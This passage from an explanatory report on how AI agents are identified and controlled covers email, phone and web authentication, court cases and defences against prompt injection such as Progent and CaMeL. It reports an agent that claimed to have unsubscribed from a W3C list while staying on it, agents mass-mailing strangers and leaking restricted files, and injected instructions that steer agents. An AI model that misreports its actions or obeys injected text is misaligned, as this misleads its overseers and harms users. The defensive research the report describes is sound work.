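Sender: Invoice agent <invoice-agent@company.example>
```

An email that names Alice in the From field and her agent in the Sender field is delegation as OAuth uses the word, since both parties remain identifiable. Recipients rarely benefit from this. An agent that sends from Alice's own account normally produces a message that carries only her address, and the standard advises leaving out the Sender field when it would repeat the From field. When the Sender field is present, some versions of Outlook show that one person sent the message "on behalf of" another, but many other programs show only the name in the From field.

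The Sender field is also weak evidence. DMARC doesn't check it, so an attacker can put any address there without affecting the DMARC result. A DKIM signature can cover the field, but that shows only that it hasn't changed since the company's server signed the message. If the field is missing, the supplier can't conclude that Alice sent the message herself.

The secretary example also assumes that a person composed the text. RFC 5322 defines the author as the person or system responsible for writing the message. If Alice said only "find out about the chairs" and the agent chose every word, the agent arguably belongs in the From field. The company could give the agent its own address and name Alice in the text. The supplier would then know it was dealing with software, but would still have to trust the agent's claim that Alice had made the request.

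### The AI Village emails

In December 2025, some well-known programmers received emails from AI agents that had their own email addresses. The agents were part of AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals while anyone can watch. On 25 December, their goal was to do "random acts of kindness". The agents interpreted this as sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*.

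One message thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, for his decades of work. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the message and Pike's furious public reply. The sender's address was `claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org`, which named the model and the project.

Nobody had forged anything, so a domain check would not have stopped the message. Pike could tell from the address what had written to him. In his reply he condemned the money spent on AI equipment and the harm he believed it did to the planet and society, and he resented being thanked by a machine for his work on simpler software. A bulk mailing would also have been hard to detect on each recipient's server if it received only one or two of the hundreds of messages. A large mail provider that serves many of the recipients could detect it more easily.

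After the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained, the agents changed course and began building a prototype in which people could opt in. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison's post and defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. He added that the team had updated the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email.

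The organisers therefore put the restriction in the agents' prompts. That may well be enough for a model that had misjudged what people would welcome. But the mail account can still send to anyone, so recipients are protected only if every model follows the instruction in every later run. A limit on the account itself, such as a list of people who have agreed to receive mail, would work even if a model ignored the instruction.

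### A mailing list that bans agents

The people who run a mailing list can set rules for its members. The Credentials Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, discusses digital identity technology on a public list. In the spring of 2026, an agent began replying to many discussions there. At a meeting on 7 April, the group's chairs reminded members that only people may post and that they must write all their messages themselves, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

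The chairs already had a policy against bots, but the agent had got past it. The minutes don't record how. Joe Andrieu, a member of the group, had emailed the agent to ask it to unsubscribe. It replied that it had, but it was still subscribed, and the chairs needed help from W3C staff to remove it.

Mailing list software typically verifies a new subscriber by emailing the address and waiting for a reply. An agent with a mail account can pass that test as easily as a person. DMARC can't enforce the group's rule about who wrote the text, because it verifies only the domain. The chairs could enforce the rule here because the agent's behaviour was conspicuous. A quieter agent that posted under a member's name might have gone unnoticed.

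The group also hasn't decided how much help from a language model a human member may accept. Mahmoud Alkhraishi, who led the meeting, mentioned people who struggle to write in English as a second language and find such help useful, but he didn't want it to overwhelm the group with long messages. The ban covers only the list, and the meeting's attendance record includes an automated notetaker.

### Telephone calls

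Alice might instead ask her agent to phone the supplier, using a synthetic voice. Phone companies in the United States and Canada use a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which the industry introduced because callers could easily display a false number. The provider where the call starts signs a record of the caller's number, the number called, the time and one of three attestation levels. The supplier's provider verifies the signature and may display a mark such as "verified" on the supplier's phone.

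| Level | What the originating provider vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number | The agent calls through the company's usual provider, from the company's own number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but hasn't established the right to use the number | The agent calls through a calling service, whose provider hasn't checked the number |
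| C (gateway) | It passed the call on from another network and doesn't know the caller | The call enters the country from a foreign network |

The customer is whoever has the account with the provider. In the second example, the customer may be the calling service that Alice's company hired, so the provider may not have even the company's name in its records. None of the levels indicates who instructed the agent or whether the speaker is a person or a machine. A call made by an AI system can get level A, while a call from a person abroad may get level C.

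A level is also only as reliable as the provider that assigns it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of someone who had nothing to do with them, but Lingo Telecom, the provider that put them on the network, had signed them at level A. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay one million dollars to settle the US Federal Communications Commission's case.

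The signatures helped investigators identify the provider responsible, but level A was misleading to the person answering the phone. The commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under US law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent before using them. The supplier's phone still can't show whether the caller obtained it.

### Web Bot Auth

Websites have had even less evidence than mail servers of who is contacting them. A browser or automated program sends a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software, but any program can copy another's. A site can also recognise an operator by its network addresses, but this is unreliable when the operator rents machines from a cloud company, which may reassign the addresses to another customer. An operator could identify itself to a site with a secret they had agreed, but it could not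 arrange one with every site on the web.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol, usually called Web Bot Auth, that lets a site verify an agent without prior arrangement. Suppose Alice asks a shopping agent from a company at `assistant.example` to find the price of a chair at `shop.example`.

First the operator creates a pair of keys. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website:

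```text
https://assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

The agent then signs its request with the secret key. Leaving out the long values, the request might look like this:

```text
GET /chairs/model-12 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1791367200;expires=1791367260;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
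Signature: sig1=:...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the website where the shop can find the operator's keys. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers: the method, the shop's name, the path and the `Signature-Agent` field. It also gives the key's identifier and the signature's lifetime, here one minute.

When the request arrives, the shop or a proxy in front of it fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the key with the matching identifier and checks the signature and the expiry time. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the shop can attribute the request to `assistant.example` and apply its own policy, for example by allowing the request or limiting how many it accepts per minute. Before this check, the address in `Signature-Agent` is unverified, and Meunier and Major forbid basing any policy on it.

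The shop has to record which website each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own site and sends the shop a request that makes it store the key. He then signs a second request with that key but names `assistant.example` in `Signature-Agent`. A shop that looks up keys by identifier alone would find his key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the wrong company. It would never fetch the real operator's file, so the operator couldn't notice the attack or prevent it by changing its keys.

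The protocol requires less protection than the example above provides. A signature must cover the shop's name, but covering the method and path is optional. If the agent signs only the required parts, anyone who obtains one request can reuse the signature like a bearer token at the same shop, with a different path or content, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Protecting the content of an order requires an additional digest, which they left optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to protect.

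If a thief steals the operator's secret key, the operator cannot revoke it. The operator can remove the public key from its file, but shops may keep using their stored copies. In the draft's sample file, a copy remains valid for a day.

### What the signature identifies

Web Bot Auth shows only that somebody who holds a key published at a particular web address signed the request. An operator normally controls its own website, so in practice this identifies the operator. However, Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address and start again. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

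The signed request doesn't identify Alice. Authenticating users and recording delegation are outside the protocol's scope, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could then track that person. If `assistant.example` has a million users, the shop can't tell them apart until they log in.

A request can carry more than one signature. In an example from the draft, a user's agent uses a remote browser run by a different company. The agent signs the request, and the browser then adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's signature. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

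Vouched, a company that sells identity products, has proposed a way to add the missing user. Its proposal, MCPI, extends the Model Context Protocol. Vouched's engineers demonstrated it to the W3C group at the same April meeting where the chairs discussed the ban. In the demonstration, a program could browse a shop's goods freely, but the checkout tool did not run and instead returned a link to a page listing the requested permissions. When the user approved them, the system created a signed credential linking the user, the agent and those permissions, and the checkout went through. W3C's minutes record that Vouched has donated the specification to two industry foundations. MCPI requires the shop to offer its goods through Model Context Protocol tools, whereas Web Bot Auth works with ordinary web pages.

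### Support, and the worry about gatekeepers

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to the IETF's web protocol group in May 2025. The working group now responsible for them adopted the main draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft is intended for the standards track but is still at its first revision under the group's name. According to the personal blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, so it is well behind schedule.

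Meunier works for Cloudflare, which runs proxies in front of many websites, and Major works for Google. An Amazon employee co-wrote a related draft on registries of signing agents. According to OpenAI's documentation, its ChatGPT agent signs its requests in this way. These examples don't show how much traffic is signed, and Meunier and Major note that most web requests are not. The implementations they list show that working software exists, but not that many websites check signatures.

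Critics worry that such a system will give a few companies control over which programs may use the web. A proxy company that serves many websites could admit signed requests from well-known operators and block the rest by default. A student with a new agent could sign every request correctly and still be blocked because she is unknown. The people who prepared the working group's remit shared this concern and wanted the design to avoid new choke points.

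The design partly addresses the objection because anyone with a website can publish a key without asking permission or paying a registry. Meunier and Major also write that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. Their protocol, they write, gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, but each website decides how to treat them.

But this reply covers who can obtain an identity, while the objection is mostly about whose identity websites will accept. The protocol leaves that open by design. A small website will probably accept its proxy company's default settings, so the company's choices could matter more than anything in the standard. Eric Rescorla has proposed anonymous authentication for bots, which the signature draft doesn't provide. The group's July agenda, published by the IETF (2026), allotted 40 minutes each to his proposal and the signature draft.

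### Amazon against Perplexity

An operator that expects a website to block its agent has little reason to identify the agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

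The assistant works inside the customer's browser. It takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). When a customer is logged in, Amazon can therefore identify the account but can't easily tell whether the customer or the assistant clicked "buy". Web Bot Auth identifies the agent rather than the customer, but it wouldn't have helped Amazon unless Perplexity had chosen to sign the requests.

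Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from the store while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals decision on how the Act applies to AI agents.

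The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because, when someone gives the assistant a task on the site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). At this stage, the judges treated the assistant as the customer's tool rather than a separate visitor. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the two laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

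The court limited its decision to the facts then before it and set no broader principles about AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. The decision doesn't establish that shopping agents may always hide what they are. Its holding on access is about who accessed Amazon's computers, not whether an operator should identify its software. The judges also found that the other conditions for an injunction, including irreparable harm and the public interest, favoured Perplexity.

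Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon has amended it. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). That claim may be easier to reconcile with the appeals court's reasoning, because an employee using the site for Perplexity isn't a customer using a tool. On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant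 on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

### What the receiving side can still prevent

A recipient's check can stop a harmful request from being carried out, but it runs too late to stop an email from disclosing confidential information. A shop verifies a request before acting on it, so it can refuse an order from a program it doesn't recognise. With email, a DKIM signature covers the body, so the receiving server has to accept the whole text before it can check the signature. If Alice's agent emails the supplier ledger to a stranger, the stranger's server already has the ledger when that check runs, and the stranger has no reason to refuse it anyway. Only a check on the company's side could have stopped the ledger from leaving.

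The receiving side is better placed to deal with large numbers of unwanted messages. A mail provider or phone company handles traffic for many people, so it can notice when one domain or customer contacts thousands of strangers. Reliable identification makes this more effective because the provider can act against the domain that sent the messages, rather than one whose name somebody forged. An operator can start again with a new domain, but the new domain won't have a good reputation.

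Delivery checks can also protect people who never agreed to deal with an agent's operator. Pike had no say in the instructions AI Village gave its agents, and the members of the W3C list couldn't configure the agent that kept replying to them. They could only block it, complain, or ask whoever ran the mail system to act. A complaint reaches somebody responsible only if the domain or account can be traced to a person, and none of these checks guarantees that.

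The supplier's server also has too little information to judge whether Alice wanted a single plausible message sent. If her agent asks the supplier to send future deliveries to a new address, the request may come from Alice or from text that somebody planted in her inbox, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC pass in both cases. For a change like that, the supplier would do better to phone Alice on a number it already has than to examine the email more closely.

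## Rules enforced inside the agent

The supplier's mail server has no way to check whether Alice wanted a message sent, and her company's gateway usually receives only the finished request. Inside the agent, her instructions, the stranger's email and the planned action are all available. Alice could add "Never send the supplier ledger outside the company" to the agent's prompt. A model developer could train its models to put her words above those in an email. A harness developer could add ordinary code that examines each tool call before running it. All three are in-agent checks, but only the code can block an action regardless of what text the model produces.

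### Why a label is not a barrier

When Alice's agent handles her mail, the harness joins the operator's instructions, Alice's request and the stranger's message into one text. It puts a marker before each part to show its role, such as "user" or "tool result". Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes

p(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

This is the probability of each possible next token, given all n tokens so far. Alice's words, the stranger's words and the markers are all among t₁ to tₙ. Nothing in the calculation stops the stranger's tokens from affecting the result, and they have to affect it for the agent to summarise his message.

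A marker is therefore only evidence about how to treat the text that follows it. It makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in the stranger's email but doesn't prevent it from doing so. By contrast, when an operating system denies a program access to a file, the denial holds regardless of what the program contains.

Models learn what the markers mean during training. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), developers deliberately teach models to prioritise instructions from more privileged roles. Ordinary training conversations reinforce this, because the model in them almost always obeys the operator's instructions. If the harness mistakenly puts a stranger's text under a privileged marker, this training makes the model more likely to follow the stranger's instructions.

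### Instructions in the prompt

A rule in the prompt is very easy to write, and many products rely on such rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 depended on the model following its prompt. Code tended to enforce developers' rules, while users' rules tended to stay in the prompt. Alice can write her rule about the ledger without anyone's help, but it will probably get the weakest enforcement in the system.

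The effect of a prompt rule is also hard to predict. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that propose responses to security incidents, with and without the same block of policy text in the prompt. Adding the text lowered the share of runs with violations from 54% to 47% for GPT but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude. An operator therefore can't assume a written rule will help without testing it on the model in use. The result comes from one family of prompts, so it doesn't show that policy text generally makes Claude less compliant.

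Some prompt measures do help, though they don't stop every attack. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in what their tools return. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25.2% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o without a defence. Repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results cut this to 14.1%, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks.

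### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its time to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, and trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of such conflicts, using three levels of privilege. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the first training-based defense against prompt injection. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on the severity of the violation, so a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules is penalized more than a conflict between lower levels.

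Training seems to have made a large difference. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, measured how often AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against several models, with and without Progent, their system for checking tool calls:

| Model that runs the agent | No added defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 4.8% | 0.3% |

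These models differ in many ways besides their training on instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that training. None of the models is current, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The figures also depend on the test. Palumbo and colleagues report 25.2% for the same model and benchmark as the 39.9% here, so success rates from different papers can't safely be compared.

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. Palumbo and colleagues cite several studies in which such attackers got past defences based on training. Even without adaptation, about one attack in fifteen succeeds at a rate of 6.8%, and a stranger can keep trying by sending Alice more emails.

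### Rules on each tool call: Progent

Progent places a check between the agent and its tools. Suppose Alice asks her agent to mail her a list of unpaid invoices. In simplified form, the policy for this task might be:

```text
allow  list_invoices   when status == "unpaid"
allow  send_mail       when recipients == ["alice@company.example"]
```

The model then reads the stranger's email and requests the ledger. Progent blocks the call because no rule covers the tool that fetches the ledger. If the model tries to write to the stranger, Progent blocks that too, because the recipient doesn't match the rule. Progent makes these decisions without using a model. It returns an error that gives the reason and repeats Alice's task, so the agent can carry on with the invoices.

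A model writes the policy, because nobody could write one by hand for every request. It works from Alice's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any outside text. This is enough for the invoice list, but not if Alice says "Do what my manager asks in this morning's email." The tools the agent needs then depend on the email, and by the time the agent has read it, an attacker's text may have reached the agent too.

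Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy during the task but limits what the proposal can do. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. To determine this, a program called an SMT solver searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. Limiting `list_invoices` to a single supplier passes. Adding the stranger's address to `send_mail` doesn't, because a message to him is such a call, and the change then needs approval. Between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker misleads the model that proposes the policies. In AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

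With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo (see the table above) and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Attacks written with knowledge of Progent succeeded only slightly more often.

The guarantee about shrinking permissions contributed little to these figures, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in the main tests to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore come mostly from the model writing sensible policies. When the researchers fixed the policy at the start, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed the reviewer knew what to look for and would reject a malicious address. Participants in the experiment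 on permission policies were much less reliable than that.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on policies that people can easily get wrong, and warns that an attacker's text might cause a policy update to loosen the limits. Requiring approval to loosen them addresses the second problem only if the approver refuses the bad changes.

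Progent also can't stop an attack that needs no extra permission. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, genuine hotel, because even a person might not notice the manipulation. Progent likewise can't stop the supplier who prompts Alice's agent to reveal a competitor's prices in its reply, since the task allows the agent to reply to that supplier.

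### Labels that record where a value came from: CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how the design works and suggests improvements. The planner receives only the user's request and writes its plan as a short program. A second, "quarantined" model reads outside text and returns values in a fixed form. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its origin and who may access it. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy for that tool.

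Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her morning's mail. The planner writes a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows her the result. One of the messages contains the stranger's request for the ledger, but the program has no step that fetches a ledger or sends mail. The stranger can't add such a step because the planner never reads his text.

The labels matter when the plan does include sending something. Suppose Alice believes the stranger is a real auditor and says, "Send this morning's auditor the document he asked for." The planner might write:

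```python
message  = find_mail(topic="audit", received="today")
address  = extract("reply address", message)
name     = extract("document requested", message)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. When the interpreter reaches the last line, the labels might be:

| Value | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
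| `message` | The stranger's email | Alice |
| `address` | The stranger's email | Alice |
| `name` | The stranger's email | Alice |
| `document`, the supplier ledger | The accounting system, selected by `name` | Finance staff |

The policy blocks the message because the recipient's address and the choice of document both came from an untrusted source, and the address doesn't belong to anyone in finance. If Alice had typed the auditor's address and named the ledger herself, both would carry her label, and the policy would only have to check whether that auditor may read the ledger. A gateway that receives the finished message can compare the address with a list, but it usually can't determine whether Alice or the stranger supplied it.

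If the auditor was genuine, CaMeL has blocked legitimate work. By default, it rejects any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data, even indirectly. Tallam and Miller, citing the original paper, report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks under this policy, but they don't give an attack success rate alongside that figure. They attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted input as equally risky. They propose allowing low-risk reading after a basic check, asking the user to confirm changes within her own files, and keeping the full checks for actions such as sending mail or money. They didn't test this proposal on CaMeL.

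CaMeL checks what goes into a tool but not what the agent tells the user, so a summary could repeat the stranger's request and Alice might carry it out herself. Information can also leak through things that carry no label, such as how long a task takes. The second model adds delay and cost, especially when the agent has many messages to read.

A later experiment gives a better idea of what labels cost. Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE, which records what each action depended on and checks it against written rules. They used it to compare two ways of handling untrusted text. One was the policy of FIDES, a label-tracking system related to CaMeL, which refuses any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Their own policy examines each action and its arguments, and asks whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an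 acceptable source. They also tested a filter that lets a model choose the permitted tools from the user's request. All four arrangements repeated the user's request in the prompt:

| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
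| Rules on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Checking individual arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with almost the same security, but the agent still lost about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. The FIDES figures may understate how well FIDES itself performs, since it also hides some tool results from the model to keep its context clean. The tool filter loses far fewer tasks than either set of rules but lets through more than three times as many attacks.

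### What the agent's process has, and what it lacks

Many rules can be checked only with knowledge of the task. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Of the 1,361 rules it found, 1,127 concerned something a computer could observe, such as running a command or changing a file. Only 26.4% of those 1,127 rules included everything a program would need to check them. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests. The remaining 9.4%, such as a rule against updating components without approval, depended on the current conversation.

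An agent working on the project has this knowledge, and a gateway usually doesn't. The same is true of Alice's exact words and her reason for a request.

But the company holds facts that the agent never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read. Nothing in the file's name or the tool's response reveals this, so the agent shares it. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were tested on 60 such cases with no attacker, and each broke the company's policy in 54 to 59 of them. Putting the policy in the prompt may not prevent this, because a rule about restricted files is of limited use to a model that can't tell which files are restricted.

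An in-agent check also depends on the process it runs in. An attacker who gains control of that process, or can edit its files, can remove the check or give it false labels. This is more likely when the agent can run commands on its own computer, and Ash's ability to edit its own instructions created a similar weakness. Prompt injection alone doesn't break a check written in code, because the harness still runs the same program and blocks the call even when the stranger's email changes what the model requests.

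Progent can run inside the agent or outside it. In library mode, the developer builds it into the agent's program. In proxy mode, it is a separate program through which the agent reaches its model and tools. According to Shi and colleagues, the proxy needs no change to the agent's code but misses built-in tools whose calls don't pass through it. The library covers those tools too, but it runs inside the process it is meant to control.

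An in-agent check also can't prove anything to outsiders. If Alice's agent emails the supplier, the supplier can't tell whether CaMeL approved the message or the operator had switched CaMeL off. The harness could attach a signed statement that the message passed, but the supplier would have to trust the harness that signed it. A token from an authorization server at least comes from a party other than the agent.

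Designers can have the agent interpret a rule and a separate part of the system enforce it. In ActPlane, the agent translates "run the tests before committing" into a precise rule, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces it. The operator's rules load before the agent starts. The agent can add rules but can't weaken the operator's, much as the holder of a macaroon can add restrictions but not remove them. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 rules this way, at about three cents each. All of them compiled, two on the second attempt.

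### The same policy in different places

Several studies compare a rule in the prompt with a program that enforces it, and the program does better in nearly all of them. Millstone and colleagues made one such comparison in their gateway test, and Palumbo and colleagues made three more. In the first of those three, an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini summarised a document that contained an attacker's instructions. The agent sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials with a prompt against leaking data, but in none with FORGE enforcing rules on where information may flow. With FORGE, it still completed the legitimate task every time.

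Another test of FORGE used a system of several agents that must get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug information. Agents working from prompts alone made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked each attempt until the agent had obtained approval. Both versions answered every question correctly. Trials took about 13% longer with FORGE, mostly because agents tried again after a refusal.

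Their largest comparison used simulated airline and shop customers, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as agents. The prompt contained the company's full policy both with and without enforcement, so the test measured what enforcement adds to a written rule. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though Gemini's airline score fell slightly. Success in these tasks requires following the company's policy, and a refusal with an explanation often helped the agent correct its mistake.

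The closest thing to a test of location is the ActPlane experiment. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and recorded five runs for each, two that complied and three that broke the rule. They then applied the same rules through different kinds of check:

| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly stopped (of 76) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
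| Code matches patterns in tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES tracks labels on tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| The kernel refuses without explanation | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| The kernel refuses and explains why | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The checks on tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of the violations, while the kernel detected more than 75%. A tool call may start a program that does the forbidden thing later, and only the kernel can observe that. The gap between the last two rows comes from the feedback agents received rather than the location of the checks. Both versions detected about the same number of violations, but agents usually corrected themselves after an explanation and usually didn't after a bare refusal.

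The experiment's design also favours the kernel. In two of the three violations for each rule, the forbidden effect happened outside the visible tool call. This exposes the weakness fairly, but ordinary violations may be less well hidden. The kernel version also kept a record of earlier events, which some of the other checks lacked. Each system also needed its own translation of the rules.

None of these studies isolates the effect of where the check runs. Palumbo and colleagues replaced or supplemented a sentence with formal rules, so both the form and the location of the rule changed. Wu and Gong built an outside enforcer that judged 93.0% of cases correctly, but it had company records that the agents lacked. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, comes close because the same software can run inside or outside the agent. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time either way, but the two modes were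 tested on different agents. The study also assumed that an attacker can't alter the agent's internals, and location should matter most when an attacker can. A proper test would run one policy engine, with the same rules and facts, inside and outside the same agent, and then give the attacker control of the agent's process.

The evidence for enforcing rules in code rather than in prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for putting the check outside the agent rather than inside it. The argument for putting the check outside rests on older reasoning about reference monitors, which these experiments neither confirm nor contradict.

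### What judgement adds

Some rules cannot be stated precisely enough for code to enforce. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) distinguishes concrete policies, which code should enforce, from fuzzy ones such as a ban on flattering the user, which only probabilistic methods can handle. Zheng and colleagues found that 17% of the rules they collected concerned reasoning, communication or style, which an operating system cannot check. Alice might reasonably tell her agent, "Don't embarrass the company in front of a supplier," but only something that interprets language can apply that instruction.

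Precise rules also stop legitimate work that nobody foresaw. In a test of 361 office and personal tasks, Zheng and colleagues had a model write rules from each task's description before the agent started. The rules prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes, but they also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had done safely without them. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE's policy has to exist before the work begins, so it can't adapt to a kind of task that its writer never considered. A system that writes policies as it goes can adapt, but nobody can guarantee that those policies match what the user wanted.

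A model can also use its judgement to refuse an action that every rule allows. If it recognises a competitor's prices in a reply to the supplier, it may leave them out, even though the gateway would let the message through. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that this resistance is useful. With no other defence, the model let through 6.8% of AgentDojo's attacks, fewer than GPT-4o did when the user's request was repeated as a defence, although the two figures come from different papers.

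Agents make errors of judgement in both directions. According to a measurement that Rashidi cites, they take harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. He found no work on access control that addresses this. In Wu and Gong's tests, the models that shared restricted files also mishandled 2 to 8 of the 60 safe requests.

The model does more harm by wrongly sending the ledger than by wrongly refusing to send a reply, because Alice can send the reply herself but can't get the ledger back. An operator can therefore reasonably let the model refuse actions that the rules allow, but shouldn't let it approve actions that the rules forbid.

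## Tracing an action back to a person, and the cost to privacy

When a harmful action gets past all of these checks, somebody has to work out what happened. Suppose Alice's company discovers in November that it has been paying a supplier's invoices into a stranger's bank account. The accounting system's log shows that the supplier's account number was changed in Alice's name at 09:42 on 7 October. An investigator needs to find out whether Alice or her agent made the change, who asked for it, and whether the agent had permission.

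### What the log has to contain

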